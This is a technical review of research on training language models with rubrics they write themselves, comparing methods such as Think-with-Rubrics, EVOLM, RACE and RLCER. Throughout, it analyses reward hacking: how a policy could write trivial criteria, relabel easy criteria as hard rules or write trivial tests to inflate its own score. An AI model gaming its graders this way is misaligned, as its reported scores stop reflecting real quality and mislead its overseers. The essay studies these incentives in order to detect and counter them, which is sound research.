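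Even in this design, easy rubrics can distort learning. Each subtask has its own rubric, and the algorithm compares the subtask's score with the average result of other attempts at the whole task. If an easy rubric gives mediocre work 0.9 and the other attempts average 0.4, the update reinforces the mediocre work with an advantage of +0.5. The *e* terms cancel only if the outputs being compared share a rubric, whether or not the update trains the rubric's words.

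Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that the indirect incentive did little damage over a few hundred updates. In one version, the model learned from its own rubric scores but wasn't trained to write rubrics. After 250 updates, it completed 72.3% of tasks in a crafting game, compared with 68.9% for an existing method that checks every subtask with a program. In a second game, it completed 51.1% after 400 updates, compared with 51.9% for the existing method, which used an external model to judge subtasks in that game. The reward in both games also included a program's check of whether the whole task had succeeded, and training without such a check might drift further.

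### Think-with-Rubrics

The most direct test of the incentive is *Think-with-Rubrics* (May 2026), in which Yu and colleagues have the policy write a rubric and an answer in a single output, each in its own tags. The model labels each criterion as a hard rule, such as a word limit, or a principle, such as being helpful. One prompt asks for advice on writing a reflective essay about college life, in English, in capitals and in no more than 30 words. The trained model turns these demands into four hard rules, adds two principles (be concise, address the request), and writes 16 words of advice in capitals. A model that reasoned freely before answering wrote in its reasoning that it had met the demand for capitals, but its answer was in ordinary type and too long.

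The reward for an output has three parts:

$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{reference}}+0.5\,R_{\text{self}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

*R*<sub>reference</sub> is the answer's score on a rubric from the OpenRubrics dataset, and *R*<sub>self</sub> is its score on the rubric the policy has just written. A separate 8-billion-parameter judge applies both rubrics and gives hard rules twice the weight of principles. Yu and colleagues trained this judge on verdicts from a larger model, and it reached 93% accuracy in their test. The policy can't make the judge more lenient because the judge's weights stay fixed, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can still write trivial criteria.

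They try to prevent this with the format reward, which depends on *n*, the number of criteria:

$$R_{\text{format}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|n-10|}{5}\right)$$

The format reward is 1 for ten criteria, 0.6 for eight or twelve, and 0 for five or fewer. An output that the program can't split into a rubric and an answer also gets 0. Yu and colleagues chose ten because it is the most common number in the OpenRubrics dataset. The format reward discourages short rubrics, but ten trivial criteria earn as much of it as ten demanding ones. A policy could therefore write ten criteria that any answer would meet and get a total reward of 0.7, out of a maximum of 1.0, for a very poor answer.

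The reference rubric penalises this only if the easier criteria lead to a worse answer. Suppose easier criteria raise *R*<sub>self</sub> by 0.2, which adds 0.10 to the total. The answer's reference score would have to fall by more than 0.33 to cancel the gain. The policy can also raise its score through the labels it chooses. If an answer meets five easy criteria and fails five difficult ones, labelling the easy ones as hard rules and the others as principles raises *R*<sub>self</sub> from 0.50 to 0.67.

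Researchers who train models to write code face the same problem with tests. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that writes both the code and the tests, and can see the code, may write trivial tests for an easy reward. They call this self-collusion but don't measure it. They require exactly five tests per output so that the model doesn't write just one, but like the ten-criteria target, this controls only the number of tests. To keep the tests difficult, they train a separate model to write them and reward that model when the code fails.

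### Better answers, less useful rubrics

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on up to 5,000 outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model. They then ran reinforcement learning with only the reference score, only the self-written score, or both. They tested the trained models on IFEval and IFBench, where programs check whether an answer follows precise instructions, and on InfoBench, whose instructions are more open-ended.

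| Training | IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-written examples only | 61.00 | 19.05 | 79.60 | 53.22 |
| Then reference rubric only | 64.87 | 23.13 | 82.44 | 56.81 |
| Then self-written rubric only | 64.69 | 25.85 | 80.98 | 57.17 |
| Then both | 65.61 | 24.83 | 83.20 | 57.88 |

Rewarding the policy for meeting its own criteria raised its average by almost 4 points, 0.36 more than rewarding it for meeting the reference criteria. That difference is too small to rank the two. But the improvement over the starting point can't simply come from easy criteria, because a scoring program that counts words or checks for capitals doesn't use the model's rubric. The reference rubric had its largest advantage over the self-written one on InfoBench, where the model trained only on its own rubric scored lowest of the three trained versions.

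Some of the benefit comes from just writing a rubric. Yu and colleagues trained two models with the same reference score and no reward for following their own criteria. The model that reasoned freely before answering averaged 54.01, 2.8 points below the model that wrote a rubric first. The free reasoning averaged 401 tokens, while the rubrics from the model trained with both scores averaged 231.

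The self-written score had a clearer advantage over the reference score in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which Yu and colleagues tested only on IFEval and IFBench. The model's average was 39.12 after fine-tuning, and it rose to 39.55 with the reference score, 41.48 with both scores and 43.21 with the self-written score alone. The self-only model improved from 55.45 to 63.96 on IFEval but stayed at about 22 on the harder IFBench, where the reference-only model fell from 22.79 to 17.35.

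The 8B model's rubrics changed differently. Yu and colleagues gave each version's rubrics to a separate Qwen3-8B judge, which used them to pick the best answers in RewardBench-2, a test for judges and reward models. The table shows the judge's accuracy.

| Type of question | Before reinforcement learning | Reference only | Self-written only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 72.42 | 75.37 | 65.05 | 74.32 |
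| Staying on topic | 90.51 | 90.71 | 82.63 | 89.90 |
| Safety | 66.22 | 59.33 | 58.44 | 61.11 |
| Mathematics | 72.68 | 79.23 | 77.05 | 80.33 |
| Precise instructions | 56.88 | 68.12 | 57.50 | 62.50 |
| **Average** | **71.74** | **74.55** | **68.13** | **73.63** |

With rubrics from the base model, the judge averaged 71.26. Training on the self-written score alone therefore made the model's rubrics less useful, even though its answers improved. Training on the reference score made the rubrics more useful, although Yu and colleagues never compared them with the reference rubrics. Rewarding the model for rubrics that led to good answers was enough to improve its rubrics.

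The self-written score accounts for only part of the decline. In all three versions, safety fell by 5 to 8 points and mathematics rose. Factual accuracy and staying on topic fell only in the self-only version, by 7 to 8 points each. That version's rubrics also helped little with precise instructions, the skill the training was meant to improve. The judge's accuracy was 57.50 with those rubrics, compared with 65.00 with the base model's.

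### Did the criteria become easier?

Easy criteria could explain the fall in usefulness, since a judge learns nothing from a criterion that every candidate meets. The criteria could also have become irrelevant or wrong, which might mislead the judge rather than just fail to help. Yu and colleagues don't report how accurate the judge was without a rubric, so it isn't clear which of these happened. They suggest that the self-only model's rubrics had become reminders to itself, which help it write but don't help a judge compare other models' answers. For example, "Keep it under 30 words" might help a model that tends to ramble, but it can't separate answers that are all short.

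They also explain why the self-written score improved the answers. In their view, it makes the model more consistent, meaning that its answers follow its own rubrics more closely. They measured consistency with the judge:

| Training | Consistency on IFEval | Consistency on IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-written examples only | 58.91 | 60.15 |
| Then reference rubric only | 68.70 | 75.12 |
| Then self-written rubric only | 69.00 | 75.45 |
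| Then both | 69.38 | 77.82 |

The figures give this explanation little support. Yu and colleagues credit the self-written score with an average gain of 14 points in consistency, but that figure compares the model trained on both scores with the model before reinforcement learning. Training on the reference score alone raised consistency by 12.4 points, and training on the self-written score alone raised it by 12.7. Better consistency may well have improved the answers, but the model became more consistent even without a reward for meeting its own criteria.

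The same figures are evidence against a large shift towards easy criteria. If the self-only model had learned to write criteria that it could always meet, its consistency should have been close to 100% and far above that of the reference-only model, which had no such incentive. The two differ by about 0.3 points, and the self-only model still misses between a quarter and a third of its own weighted criteria. Giving the self-written score more weight didn't harm the answers either. The average was 57.10 when the reference score had the larger weight, 57.13 with equal weights and 57.88 when the self-written score had the larger weight.

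This evidence is indirect, because consistency depends on both the rubric and the answer. Let *C*(*R*, *Y*) be the average score of answers *Y* on rubrics *R*, with 0 for the model before training and 1 for the model after it. The change in consistency is then

$$C(R_1,Y_1)-C(R_0,Y_0)=\underbrace{C(R_1,Y_0)-C(R_0,Y_0)}_{\text{easier criteria}}+\underbrace{C(R_1,Y_1)-C(R_1,Y_0)}_{\text{better-fitting answers}}$$

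The term that measures easier criteria compares the same old answers' scores on the new and old rubrics. Yu and colleagues report only the total. Two models with the same total could differ in both terms, for instance if the self-only model wrote easier criteria but followed them less carefully. Researchers could measure ease directly, without new training, by saving the rubrics from several points in a run and having the judge apply all of them to one fixed set of answers. If the scores rose from one set of rubrics to the next, the criteria would be getting easier.

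Three features of the experiment may have kept the criteria from becoming easier. The policy learned to write rubrics from Gemini's examples, so it started by imitating a stronger model. Training was also short, with the best results at around 90 steps, or some 23,000 outputs, so a slow drift might not have shown up. Finally, all the tasks were about following instructions. When a user asks for capitals and a 30-word limit, a rubric that omits them is obviously incomplete. A request for medical advice or a short story gives the policy much more freedom to choose easy criteria, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method on such open-ended work.

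Researchers have measured how the choice of reward affects how easy a model's programming tests are to pass. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to write both programs and tests, and compared two rewards for the tests over 100 steps. The simple reward gave a test a point if every correct program passed it, even if every faulty program passed it too. The other reward also took into account how many faulty programs the test caught. Faulty programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests under the simple reward and 36.5% under the other. They passed 14.7% and 9.1%, respectively, of the tests that were themselves wrong.

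The simple reward therefore led to more permissive tests, even though it was less open to abuse than a reward for meeting one's own criteria. It counted only programs that had already passed the dataset's tests, so the model couldn't earn it by writing tests to suit its faulty code. But the comparison is only between two trained models, so it doesn't show whether the tests became easier than they were before training.

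## Can the author be rewarded for telling better answers from worse?

Wang, Yang and colleagues' stricter reward for programming tests suggests a general remedy, which is to reward the rubric's author when its criteria lead a judge to score a better answer above a worse one. A criterion that every answer meets then earns no reward. The dataset's own tests establish which program is faulty, but for advice or essays, a method that relies only on the model has to use the model's own outputs to determine which answer is better.

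### How EVOLM rewards the author

*EVOLM*, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, uses one Qwen3-8B model as author and policy, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B as judge. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps each, until the policy has had 500 updates:

1. In the policy phase, the author writes one rubric for each question without seeing any answers, and GRPO trains the policy on the judge's scores for eight answers.
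2. In the author phase, the method takes two of the policy's answers to a question and treats one as better. The author writes several candidate rubrics, the judge scores both answers with each, and GRPO reinforces the rubrics that earn the highest reward.

The reward for a rubric *r* on a question *q* is

$$R(r)=0.7\,\big[J(q,r,a^+)-J(q,r,a^-)\big]+0.3\,F(r)$$

where *J* is the judge's score from 0 to 1, *a*⁺ is the answer treated as better and *a*⁻ is the other one. The difference in brackets is the margin. *F* is 1 if a program can read the rubric and finds at least two criteria with positive weights that sum to about 1, and 0 otherwise.

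Li and colleagues derive the margin from a standard model of preferences, in which the probability of preferring one answer rises with the gap between the two scores. The reward that follows from this model is the logarithm of that probability, but they use the gap itself.

Suppose the question is one of theirs: what is the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48? The correct answer is 144, from a 12-by-12 square. The answer treated as better derives this. The other tries several rectangles, stops at 10 by 14, and gives 140. The author has written four rubrics, all in a valid format:

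| Rubric | Score of *a*⁺ | Score of *a*⁻ | Margin | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a weight of 0.8 on giving the answer 144 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.86 | +1.45 |
| Has five general criteria about method | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
| Has only criteria that both answers meet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.27 |
| Puts a weight of 0.5 on comparing several rectangles | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −1.34 |

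The update makes the first kind of rubric more likely and the last kind less likely. The easy rubric earns only the format reward, so the author no longer has an incentive to write trivial criteria. It now has an incentive to agree with whatever determined which answer was better.

*EVOLM* has three ways of deciding this, none of which uses human labels:

| Method | Treated as better | Treated as worse | What it assumes |
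|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal contrast | The current policy's answer | The policy's answer from 20 to 100 steps earlier | Training has improved the policy |
| Inferred question | An answer to the real question | An answer to a question that the model guessed from the first answer | The guess misses part of the real question |
| Rubric-conditioned | An answer written with a rubric in the prompt | An answer written without it | Following the rubric improves the answer |

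The third assumption is the most obviously circular, since a rubric that demanded rhyming couplets would also separate the two answers. Li and colleagues describe using all three methods as the default, but according to their appendix, the main run used only temporal contrast. That run produced the best policy, which averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks. The other two methods each resulted in 68.6%, and all three together in 67.8%.

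### Fewer labels, more specifics

On 100 fixed prompts, training reduced the share of criteria that were only labels from 21.9% to 0.3% and raised the share that contained a specific expected value from 6.9% to 19.3%. The average rubric shrank from five criteria to three, but each criterion became about twice as long.

One prompt asks for a summary that uses the word "innovation" at least twice in every paragraph and avoids two other words. The untrained model wrote the labels "Keyword Frequency" and "Exclusion of Forbidden Words", which leave the judge to work out the details. The trained model named the words and how many times "innovation" must appear, which a small judge can check by matching text.

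These percentages come from simple rules. Any criterion of 40 characters or fewer counts as a label. At step 100, the author wrote "Provides the correct maximum area (144)", which has 39 characters and would count as a label even though it contains the answer.

The author's prompt also suggests writing answers into criteria, so the author didn't discover this by itself. For questions with short answers, the prompt suggests a criterion of the form "the answer is equivalent to XXX", with a weight such as 0.8. Training made such criteria more common, since the share of criteria with specific values was still 6.9% at step 100. In a run whose prompt lacked the suggestion, that share rose only from 5.1% to 7.3%, but that run probably also used a different reward.

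Chen, Jiang and colleagues reran the alternating scheme in October 2026 and found a smaller change. Labels made up 9% of the criteria at step 200 and 12% at step 1,000. At step 1,000, 14.5% of the criteria contained specific values.

Training made the author's criteria more useful on tests with outside labels. On RewardBench-2, the 1.7B judge picked the best answer 46.0% of the time with the trained author's criteria, compared with 26.2% with the untrained author's. The accuracy of an 8B judge that had taken no part in training rose from 39.7% to 62.4%, so the author had learned more than how to write criteria that suited one small judge. Li and colleagues also tested how often the criteria ranked medical answers from HealthBench in the same order as the physicians' rubrics. Agreement rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, where guessing would give about 50%.

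### When the criterion contains a wrong answer

A criterion that contains the expected answer makes grading easy, but the author may have the answer wrong. By step 500, the author's criterion for the rectangle described 144 as "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2". Half the perimeter is 24, so dividing by 2 and then squaring gives 144, but squaring first gives 288.

Suppose the author had written a criterion requiring the answer 288, with a weight of 0.8, when the correct answer was 144. Suppose also that six of the policy's eight answers gave 144 and two gave 288. If all eight meet the other criteria, the six correct answers score 0.2 and the two wrong ones score 1.0. Their advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, so the update pushes the policy toward the wrong answer.

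The margin reward does little to prevent this. If both answers in a pair give 144, a criterion requiring 144 and one requiring 288 both produce a margin of zero. The two criteria earn different rewards only when the answers differ, and then the reward is higher for requiring the value in the answer treated as better, whether or not that value is correct. Under temporal contrast, the author therefore learns to predict what the current policy tends to answer.

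A related method, which samples many answers from a model and treats the most frequent one as correct, has the same weakness. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem in a mathematics test. Very frequent answers were usually right and rare ones usually wrong, but answers of middling frequency could be right or wrong, and they caused many of the false rewards. *EVOLM*'s rubric author has less evidence that its answer is correct, because it writes the answer without a vote among samples.

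Li and colleagues don't report how often the answers in the criteria were correct. Most were probably correct on easy mathematics, since the trained policy solves about 95% of such problems. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the policy is right only 54% of the time, and an author with the same weights is unlikely to do much better.

The judge might sometimes overrule a wrong reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers in question-answering tests with wrong ones and found that judges often failed to follow them when they conflicted with the judges' own knowledge. This tendency offers some protection against a wrong reference answer, although it makes grading worse when the reference is right. A 1.7B judge probably won't often be right where an 8B author is wrong, though.

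### How much the policy gained

Using the trained author instead of the untrained one raised the policy's average from 67.5% to 69.3%. The whole gain came from two programming tests, HumanEval+, which rose by 12.5 points, and MBPP+, which rose by 10.1. The other ten benchmarks fell slightly on average.

Li and colleagues also compared joint training with sequential training, in which they trained the rubric author first and then froze it while the policy learned. Joint training reached 69.3% and the better sequential run 68.3%. These runs also differed in the kind of answer pair they used, because temporal contrast needs newer answers and a frozen policy produces none. When both methods used the same kind of pair, joint training led by 0.6 points for inferred questions and 0.3 for rubric-conditioned answers.

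Sharing weights between the author and the policy did not measurably harm the policy, which averaged 69.3% with either shared or separate models. The separate author's criteria did somewhat better on RewardBench-2 (48.4%, against 46.0% for the shared model's). Li and colleagues suggest this may reflect mild self-preference in the shared model's criteria, but each setup was run only once, so the difference could also be chance.

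The size of the judge had no consistent effect on the policy:

| Judge | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench-2 with the author's criteria | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.7B | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 4B | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8B | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| 14B | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| 32B | 66.5% | 67.7% |

Li and colleagues suggest that larger judges can work with vague criteria, so the author has less incentive to be precise. The 14B result doesn't fit that explanation. An earlier workshop version, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, used a simpler reward and reported 70.0% with the 0.6B judge, compared with 69.5% for joint training.

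Chance differences between training runs are a simpler explanation. Scores on HumanEval+ alone ranged from 72% to 86% as the judge changed. Noise in the test can't account for that, because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of about half a point when the same model repeats HumanEval+. If training runs vary this much, differences of one or two points in the average are weak evidence for any of *EVOLM*'s design choices.

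When Li and colleagues dropped the format reward and gave the author a point just for putting the pair in the right order, only 23% of its rubrics still had a valid format at the end. Yet the policy reached 69.5%, one of the best results and slightly higher than in the main run. The judge could presumably still read many of the malformed rubrics, but the result shows that the policy's score depends only loosely on the quality of the criteria.

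Even a large gain in the policy wouldn't prove that the criteria were informative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a math test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The effect of random rewards was small or negative in two other model families, and researchers still disagree about the cause. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has since reported a similar effect in an OLMo-2 model, whose accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% under random rewards. Training can make a model use abilities it already has, almost regardless of what the reward measures. Repeating *EVOLM*'s training with random scores in place of the judge's would show how much of its gain arises this way.

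### Are later answers better?

Temporal contrast assumes that later answers tend to be better than earlier ones, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. The author learns what makes answers better if the policy is improving, but learns to reward whatever changed if the policy changes without improving.

Suppose that the judge scores each criterion correctly. Let *w* be a criterion's weight, and let *p*<sub>new</sub> and *p*<sub>old</sub> be the shares of current and earlier answers that meet it. The expected margin is then

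$$E[\text{margin}]=\sum_j w_j\,\big(p_{j,\text{new}}-p_{j,\text{old}}\big)$$

The author therefore earns reward for any criterion that the policy now meets more often, for whatever reason. If the share of answers that end with a summary has risen from 40% to 60%, a criterion that asks for a summary, with a weight of 0.5, adds 0.1 to the expected margin. If the share of factually correct answers has stayed at 70%, a criterion that asks for correct facts adds nothing. In the next policy phase, the policy earns reward for writing summaries, so even more of its answers contain them, and the author can again earn reward on its next set of pairs by asking for summaries.

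Drift in style may even be easier for the author to learn from than improvement, because it can give a much more consistent signal. Suppose that accuracy rises from 70% to 71% between the earlier and later answers, and that the errors are independent. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, the later answer is correct only 51% of the time. Among pairs where only one answer has a summary, the later answer has it 69% of the time.

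One of Li and colleagues' examples may show such a drift. A user writes that they constantly feel dread and asks for help understanding it. At step 100, the heaviest criterion (0.40) is an accurate explanation of dread. By step 1,000, the heaviest is coping strategies (0.60), and possible causes have a weight of 0.30. Coping strategies may well help this user, but they aren't what the user asked for. The same shift would have occurred if the policy had started giving more advice.

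Whether later answers were better depends on how far the policy improved, and Li and colleagues' results don't include the untrained policy. Ettinger and colleagues published scores for the untrained Qwen3-8B on most of the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Untrained Qwen3-8B | After *EVOLM* |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 69.1 | 68.5 |
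| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| PopQA (facts) | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| AGI-Eval (exams) | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| **Average** | **73.0** | **73.5** |

The two groups may have used different settings, so small differences mean little. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the untrained model scored 84.4 and no policy in Li and colleagues' main comparison exceeded 72. The table leaves out these scores because the settings probably explain most of the gap. It also leaves out Li and colleagues' IFEval score of 37.7, because their program checked the model's private reasoning along with its answer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues checked only the final answers of their rerun, which scored 77.6 on IFEval. The untrained model had scored 87.4 in Ettinger and colleagues' tests, which also removed the reasoning, so the answers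 after training may have been worse at following precise instructions.

These figures give little support to the assumption that later answers are better. If 500 updates raised the average by about half a point, two answers written 20 to 100 steps apart would hardly differ in expected quality. In the rerun, the average of five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000. The policy may have improved more on open-ended chat, which is part of the training data but which these benchmarks barely cover.

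Yet the author's criteria improved on tests with outside labels, so the author can't have learned only from drift. Temporal contrast may not explain the improvement. When Li and colleagues froze the policy and trained the author on inferred questions, it scored 47.2% on RewardBench-2, slightly above the main run's 46.0%.

Many of the training prompts are mathematics problems, so researchers could test the assumption by having a program count how often only the later answer in a pair is correct and how often only the earlier one is. They could also train an author on the same pairs with the two answers in random order. If it did as well as *EVOLM*'s, the original order made no difference to the training.

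### When the rubric stops separating the answers

The margin reward is meant to keep the criteria discriminative as the policy changes, but it didn't fully succeed in Chen, Jiang and colleagues' rerun. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of answer groups with identical rewards stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. Because the jump appears at only one checkpoint, it may not reflect a lasting trend. Li and colleagues sample further to replace such groups, as *DAPO* does, so the harm is mostly wasted computation.

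Chen, Jiang and colleagues argue that a fixed timetable can't respond to this, because identical rewards can mean either that the rubric failed to separate answers that differ or that the answers are much the same. Their method, RACE, tries to tell these cases apart. It first flags a group of answers if their scores have a very small standard deviation or if about 70% of the pairs are tied. It then measures how varied the answers are in wording and in meaning. If both measures are low, RACE ignores the group. Otherwise it counts the rubric as failed and stores two of the answers for training the author.

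But answers can differ in wording and meaning without differing in quality. Eight sound proofs that use different methods all deserve full marks, yet RACE would treat their equal scores as a flaw in the rubric.

The test for uniform answers also looks too strict to catch many cases. RACE measures how varied the wording is by dividing the number of distinct trigrams by the total number, and the published threshold is 0.05. If trigrams are three-word sequences, as is usual, eight identical answers with no internal repetition have a ratio of 1/8, or 0.125. RACE would count even these as varied and again treat the rubric as the problem.

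RACE also replaces the fixed schedule with triggers. It switches to training the author when a moving average of the share of groups with high and nearly equal scores reaches a threshold, initially 40%. It switches back to the policy when the author's average reward over the last five steps is barely higher than over the previous five. RACE adjusts the thresholds during training to keep policy phases near 25 steps and author phases near 12. Over 500 policy updates, it needed 200 author updates, while the fixed schedule needed 500.

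RACE's policy averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for *EVOLM*, and its author's criteria reached 49.2% on RewardBench-2, compared with 46.0%. The RACE figures come from three runs, while Chen, Jiang and colleagues took the policy scores for *EVOLM* from Li and colleagues' paper. When a fixed timetable replaced the triggers, the policy's average fell to 71.3%, so the triggers seem to matter. The advantage is fragile, since either shortening the target phases or discarding fewer groups lowered the average to 71.4%.

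### The failed rubric's ranking

RACE doesn't use temporal contrast. Both of its stored answers come from the same group, so neither is later than the other. It treats the answer that scored highest under the failed rubric as better and the one that scored lowest as worse. If *m*<sub>old</sub> is the gap between those two scores and *m* is the gap under a new rubric, the author's reward is

$$R=\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

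where "clip" limits the result to between −1 and 1. A new rubric that reverses the failed rubric's order therefore gets a negative reward, even if the failed rubric had the order wrong.

Suppose that eight answers all deserve 1.0, but the judge wrongly fails one of them on a criterion worth 0.2. Then 21 of the 28 possible pairs (75%) are tied, so RACE counts the rubric as failed. It stores the misjudged answer as the worse of a pair, with an old margin of 0.2. A new rubric that correctly gives both answers the same score earns a reward of 0. One that scores the misjudged answer 0.1 higher than the other earns −0.5, and one that repeats the full error earns 1.

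The failed rubric would itself earn the maximum reward on this pair, and on any other pair that it separated by at least 0.05. The formula rewards the author for matching the old margin but not for exceeding it. Most new rubrics didn't match it, since only 12% of the rewards reached either limit. One reason may be that the gap between the highest and lowest of eight noisy scores is usually larger than the real difference in quality.

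If all eight answers have the same score, a fixed rule picks the two to store and their order means nothing. This seems to be uncommon, since the old margin was below 0.025 in only about 5% of the cases that Chen, Jiang and colleagues examined. The new rubric therefore usually learns from a preference based on a real difference in the failed rubric's scores. Such preferences may be right more often than not, because a rubric that nearly every answer satisfies can still give a lower score to one with a real fault. The improvement on RewardBench-2 suggests that they are, but Chen, Jiang and colleagues don't report checking the stored order against any outside judgement.

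Other methods reward separation without deciding in advance which answer is better. *EvoRubrics* (2026) bases the reward on the spread of the scores, with an optional comparison to a reference rubric. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) rewards the author for criteria with a high *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the policy's answers that meet the criterion. As the paper points out, reversing every verdict leaves this reward unchanged, so a criterion that favours the worse answers can earn as much as one that favours the better ones. The method therefore also rewards the author when the same criteria reproduce the rankings in lists of answers from an existing dataset.

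With both rewards, the author's criteria averaged 58.1% on six tests of judging. Without the outside rankings the average was 56.9%, and without the reward for separation it was 52.7%. The rankings added only 1.2 points, perhaps because an untrained model's criteria already tend to favour better answers and mainly need to separate them more clearly from worse ones. But the policy stayed fixed, so this comparison couldn't detect drift that builds up as the author and policy adapt to each other.

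## How much outside checking does the loop need?

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* uses ranked answers from outside the loop, so the model can't alter them by changing what it writes. Other methods keep different things fixed, such as the correct answers to the training questions, the judge's weights or some of the criteria. Each of these prevents drift only in what it checks.

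### Checking criteria against correct answers

Sheng and colleagues use an answer key. In their method, RLCER (February 2026), a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, then reads each attempt and writes 5 to 15 criteria for good reasoning. A separate verifier checks the attempts against the criteria. A criterion counts as valid only if

$$\text{corr}(v,z)>0.2\quad\text{and}\quad\text{std}(v)>0$$

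*v* records which attempts meet the criterion, and *z* records which reach the correct final answer. The correlation is positive if correct attempts meet the criterion more often than wrong ones. The second condition excludes saturated criteria.

One of the paper's problems asks how many years after 2013 and before 10000 consist of four consecutive digits in any order. The correct answer is 149. Suppose that five of the eight attempts find it:

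| Criterion | Correct attempts that meet it | Wrong attempts that meet it | Correlation | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out years before 2014 before counting | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.47 | yes |
| Uses a bullet point for each set of digits | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | −0.07 | no |
| Restates the question | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | undefined | no |

The author's reward is the share of its criteria that are valid, one in three here, plus a point for correct formatting. The policy gains a point for a correct final answer or loses one for a wrong answer, and gains up to one point for reasoning that meets the valid criteria. The author therefore gains nothing from criteria that are easy or unrelated to getting the answer right.

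Eight attempts are very few for estimating a correlation. If five of them meet a criterion unrelated to correctness, the correlation will exceed 0.2 in 29% of cases. Such a criterion makes the author's reward noisier but does the policy little harm, because it passes only if the correct attempts on that problem meet it more often than the incorrect ones.

Sheng and colleagues compared RLCER with training on correct answers alone. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics competitions and four sets of general questions.

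| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples | 29.71 | 35.59 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers | 42.06 | 46.92 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers and valid criteria | 42.92 | 48.25 |

The criteria added 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger, while the answer key alone had already added more than 11. The 8B model's improvement on the 2024 AIME, from 34.8% to 37.5%, is less than one question out of 30, and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 38.3% to 36.5%.

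As training went on, meeting the criteria became more strongly correlated with correct answers, and the policy's score on them fell even as its accuracy rose. When the rubric author was rewarded only for formatting, the correlation stayed flat and the policy's score rose. Linking the rubric author's reward to correct answers therefore seems to have kept the criteria relevant and difficult.

In another run, Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and trained the policy only on its score for meeting the criteria. Accuracy still improved on two mathematics competitions. It did not improve with random scores, so not just any reward would have produced the gain. But this run doesn't show that a model can manage without an answer key. As the paper defines it, the score counts only valid criteria, and RLCER needs the answer key to decide which are valid. Even an irrelevant criterion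 that passed the validity check by luck would direct reward towards correct attempts. Scoring the policy on all its criteria, valid or not, would be a fairer test.

RLCER also depends on a stronger model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking. Doubao supplied 40,000 examples for the initial fine-tuning, half of them solutions and half rubrics, and the verdicts used to train the 4B verifier. Even Doubao had trouble writing useful rubrics. When it wrote criteria after reading an answer, it listed only things the answer already did. Sheng and colleagues changed the prompt to require that the answer score below the midpoint of the rubric, and Doubao then began to look for weaknesses. A model that reads an answer before writing a rubric may thus fit the criteria to that answer, even when it didn't write the answer itself.

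RLCER's main limitation is that it needs questions with checkable answers, which are also the questions that need rubrics least. A request for advice about blood pressure, for example, has no checkable answer to provide the *z* in the formula. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the approach works for questions like this.

### EvoRubric's substitute for an answer key

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, replace the answer key with several weaker checks. They published the method in May 2026 and revised the paper in October. It trains one Qwen3 model, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, as both author and policy on medical, writing and science questions. Before training, the model writes a base rubric for each question, and this rubric never changes. One training cycle then runs as follows:

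1. The policy writes eight answers to a question.
2. The same model, as author, reads the answers, the base rubric and any criteria stored from earlier cycles. It writes four candidate rubrics, each with up to ten new criteria worth between −10 and 10 points.
3. A frozen copy of the model from before training screens the new criteria and rejects the ones it considers invalid.
4. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that also stays frozen, grades the eight answers on the criteria that remain.
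5. The author earns reward for criteria that pass the screen, separate the answers and agree with the other candidate rubrics.
6. The policy earns reward for its score on the base rubric, the stored criteria and the new rubrics that agree well enough with the others.
7. The method deletes stored criteria that have become saturated. It then adds criteria from the candidate rubric with the highest agreement, keeping at most ten per question and discarding the oldest first.

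The base rubric accounts for half of the policy's maximum reward before any length penalty. Training can't make this half easier, but its criteria still come from the model itself.

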